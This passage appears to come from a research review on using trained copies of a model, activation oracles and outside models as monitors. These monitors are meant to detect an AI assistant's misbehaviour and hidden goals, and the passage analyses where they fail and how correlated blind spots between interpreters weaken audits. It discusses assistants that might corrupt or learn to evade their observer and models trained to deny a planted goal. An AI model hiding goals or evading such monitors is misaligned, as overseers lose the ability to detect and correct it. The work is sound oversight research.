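The observer's score of 0.907 comes from its answer tokens. The percentages it wrote after reasoning scored only 0.823, level with GLM-5.3's 0.822. Reinforcement learning had raised that score from 0.719 and nearly tripled the length of the observer's reasoning, but it did not close the gap with the answer tokens.

The researchers mainly blame the answer format. Suppose the token probabilities are 97% for a case of misbehaviour and 94% for an innocent one, which ranks the two correctly. If the observer writes "95%" for both, the pair is tied and counts as 0.5 instead of 1 in the AUROC. Measuring the token probabilities after the observer has reasoned would show whether the format or the reasoning is responsible.

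The paper scores these tests only by AUROC. The reward should encourage calibration, but nobody has measured whether the observer's percentages match real frequencies on new kinds of misbehaviour.

### The test that the oracle won

The activation oracle beat the observer on one further test, in which each method had to predict features of a reply the assistant had not yet written, such as its first words or the example it would name. Of 489 multiple-choice questions, the oracle got 71% right, the observer 63%, the assistant itself 58% and GLM-5.3 48%.

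The oracle had an advantage because the questions came from a dataset made by the developers of its training recipe. *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models* (Choi et al.) describes the recipe. The paper is dated August 2026 on the *Research* page of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. The recipe feeds the oracle activations from every layer of the target, and a fifth of the training examples ask the oracle to predict an ordinary reply. But half of the observer's initial examples were also predictions, and it processes the same prompt with nearly the same weights. The observer probably had access to the information, but it did not learn in training to use all of it.

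The results for specific examples suggest that sharing weights is not enough by itself to predict a reply accurately. Qwen was right 62% of the time when asked directly which example or value its reply would name. It was right 39% of the time when given the prompt as quoted text and asked about "the assistant", hardly better than GLM-5.3 at 35%. Qwen may prepare a reply only when it processes the prompt as a request to itself. If so, a copy that reads quoted text is a weaker control than it appears, because it may not use everything it could work out from the text.

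### Are models better at explaining themselves?

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, more directly compared copies of the target with other models as explainers. They trained an explainer to describe the kind of text that activates a given direction inside Llama 3.1 8B, using directions from a sparse autoencoder. The table shows how well the descriptions matched reference descriptions, and how well they worked for whole activations, which the training did not include. The second score is the correlation, times 100, between real activation strengths and those another model predicts from the description.

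| Explainer | Match with reference descriptions (out of 100) | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target | 76 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its chat version | 77 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a translation fitted in advance | 74 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without one | 64 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B, without one | 70 | 21 |

Models closely related to the target did about as well as the target itself, while a much larger Llama did worse. Much of the larger model's difficulty came from the format of the vectors, since a translation fitted in advance raised its score on whole activations from 13 to 34. These results suggest that an explainer does better when its activations resemble the target's, but they give no sign of knowledge that only the target has.

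In another of their tests, the explainer reads only text, which avoids the problem of format. It gets a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and predicts how the target's answer would change without the hint. With Qwen3-8B as the target, a trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83% of the time and a trained Llama 3.1 8B 58% of the time. Qwen without this training was exactly right only 9% of the time, so a model doesn't report by default what it can learn to report about itself.

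*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with explanations in ordinary prose. It compared a model's explanation of its own answer with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. A third model used each explanation to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model's own explanations improved the predictions more, even when the other explainer was stronger.

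The contrary evidence comes from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), which tested whether models can predict their own responses to edited prompts. In one example, a short misleading addition to a school mathematics problem changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts by GPT-5.5 and all ten by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models said no when asked whether the addition would change their answers.

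Reinforcement learning improved such predictions in three smaller models. But when Zeng and colleagues trained models to estimate how often an edit would change an answer, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. They did find an advantage in self-prediction when they paired Qwen3-8B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that success depends at least as much on the explainer's general ability as on whether it is explaining itself. Barez and colleagues also cite Song and colleagues, who found that models estimated their own sampling temperature no better than that of other models.

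A stronger explainer can hide an own-model advantage, though. Suppose Qwen predicts Qwen correctly 80% of the time and Llama 75% of the time, while Llama predicts Qwen 60% of the time and Llama 65% of the time. Qwen is then the better predictor of Llama, by 10 points. But each model does 5 points better on itself than on the other. To cancel out differences in general ability, researchers can average the two leads that a model has over the other when it predicts itself:

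own-model advantage = [(80 − 60) + (65 − 75)] / 2 = 5 points

The same calculation also helps avoid the opposite mistake of overstating the value of sharing weights. If Qwen is also better than Llama at explaining Llama, then its 25-point lead at explaining Qwen is not entirely due to sharing weights.

### Explanations that follow changed behaviour

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so its explanations could describe an earlier version. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this on Qwen3-8B. They trained it to say how its answer would change without a hint or some other cue, using labels from its behaviour before training. They also penalised changes in its ordinary answers, but those answers still drifted.

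The useful cases are those where the old and new behaviour call for different explanations. The original model might switch from A to B when the hint is removed, while the trained model answers B either way. In these cases, the trained model's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. A model that only imitated its labels would have favoured explanations of the old behaviour, as happened when Guo and colleagues removed the penalty on changed answers.

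Replacing all of Qwen's labels with Llama's, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of the examples, lowered the explanations' accuracy from 88% to 69%. The explanations still matched Qwen's behaviour better than they matched Llama's.

Guo and colleagues swapped activations between prompts to test whether explaining and answering use the same internal computation. Swaps that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 across layers and positions. Without the penalty on changed answers, the correlation was 0.53. This is causal evidence that the explanations depend on some of the same activations as the behaviour. However, an "explanation" here is only a prediction of the answer without the cue, and the model may produce it by working out that answer. It can show an auditor that the cue mattered without showing how the cue affected the answer.

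These results are relevant to the observer because its assistant's behaviour also drifted. When the observer's researchers sampled new replies from the fine-tuned assistant, only 70% of the prediction labels and 34% of the labels about finished replies still applied. Some of those labels describe details of a single reply, so they might not have applied to new replies from the original Qwen either. If the observer's answers follow changed behaviour as Guo and colleagues' explanations do, out-of-date labels are a smaller problem than they appear from these figures.

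### When the assistant's faults reach the observer

When the behaviour and the report share a computation, a fault in it can also affect both. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* leaves open whether a misaligned assistant would corrupt its observer. Training the observer clearly affected the assistant. Questioning the assistant directly then detected misbehaviour with a mean AUROC of 0.892, up from 0.776. The researchers therefore think the assistant's tendencies could plausibly spread to the observer. They advise developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, because this could teach it to evade the observer.

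Guo and colleagues offer some reassurance about accidental changes. They trained a model on warm, empathetic dialogue, which tends to increase sycophancy, and its explanations reflected the shift without new labels. But nothing in that training rewarded the model for hiding the change, and the observer study did not include models with hidden goals. A direct test would be to train the assistant role to pursue a planted goal and deny having it, give the observer role no further training, and then ask the observer about the goal.

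They also leave open whether the observer introspects or has only learned to predict behaviour. Every training label comes from the assistant's outputs, so an observer could score perfectly without reporting any internal state. Injecting a concept into the shared activations, as Lindsey did, could help tell introspection from prediction.

Some labels also quote text that the observer never received. In 15% of the examples about finished replies, the correct answer quotes at least 25 characters from other replies that Haiku had read at the same time. These examples train the observer to invent quotations, and the researchers did not evaluate its free-form answers.

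### Two interpreters with the same blind spot

An auditor who doubts one interpreter may consult a second. Suppose each misses 20% of hidden goals. If their errors are independent, both miss the same goal in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If they miss exactly the same goals, both miss 20%, and the second adds nothing. In between, the rate is

both miss = m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between the misses, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones.

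The correlation determines how much comfort an auditor can take from two clean reports. Imagine 100 models with a hidden goal and 100 without, and interpreters that never raise a false alarm. After one clean report, the chance that a model has a hidden goal is 20/120, or 17%. The second report changes it as follows:

| Correlation between misses | Goals that both miss | Chance of a hidden goal after two clean reports |
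|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4/104 = 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 12/112 = 11% |
| 1 | 20% | 20/120 = 17% |

Two copies of the target may miss the same things because they start from the same weights and may also share a training recipe and a source of training activations. Fornasiere and colleagues trained one oracle on a model fixated on Italian food and another on a model fixated on military submarines. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), each oracle under-detected its own model's fixation but caught the other model's. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles similarly did worst on their own secret words. Two oracles trained on the Italian-food model would probably agree that nothing was wrong with it.

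Using a different method does not guarantee independent errors. *Telling FIBS* used an early version of Transluce's oracle as a second reading alongside its probe, and both methods read the same model's activations over the same prompt. Agreement between them is evidence against a fault specific to the probe. But if those activations contained no trace of a lie, both methods would miss it.

### A second reader from another family

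An interpreter built on another model family doesn't share the target's weights, so its errors should overlap less with the target's, but it will usually make more of them. In Li, Guo and colleagues' tests, using Qwen instead of Llama to describe Llama's activations lowered the score from 50 to 21, and using Llama instead of Qwen to predict the effect of hints lowered accuracy from 83% to 58%.

Even so, a weak outsider can be more useful as a second reader than another copy. If two copies each miss 20% of hidden goals and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 12% of the goals. If an outsider that misses 40% replaces one of the copies, and its errors are independent of the other copy's, the pair will miss only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. The mixed pair does better as long as the outsider misses less than 60%.

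Using two independent interpreters can increase false alarms. Suppose each interpreter wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, and the auditor investigates whenever either one raises a flag. If their errors are independent, they will trigger an investigation for 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of harmless models, compared with only 5% if their errors are identical. Requiring both interpreters to agree removes most of the false alarms, but the auditor then misses problems that only one of them catches.

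Models from different families are not fully independent either. They learn from much of the same web text, and researchers may train them on the same labels. Inkling-Small, Nemotron and the observer all learned from question-and-answer examples that Haiku wrote, so a mistake that Haiku makes regularly could reach all three. Some goals may also be hard for every reader to detect because they leave little trace in the activations or the text.

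An auditor can estimate the correlation between the two interpreters' errors by running both on models with planted secrets and counting the secrets that both miss. If each misses 20 secrets out of 100 and both miss the same 12, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5. That estimate holds for planted secrets, but the errors may overlap more on goals a model acquired in ordinary training.
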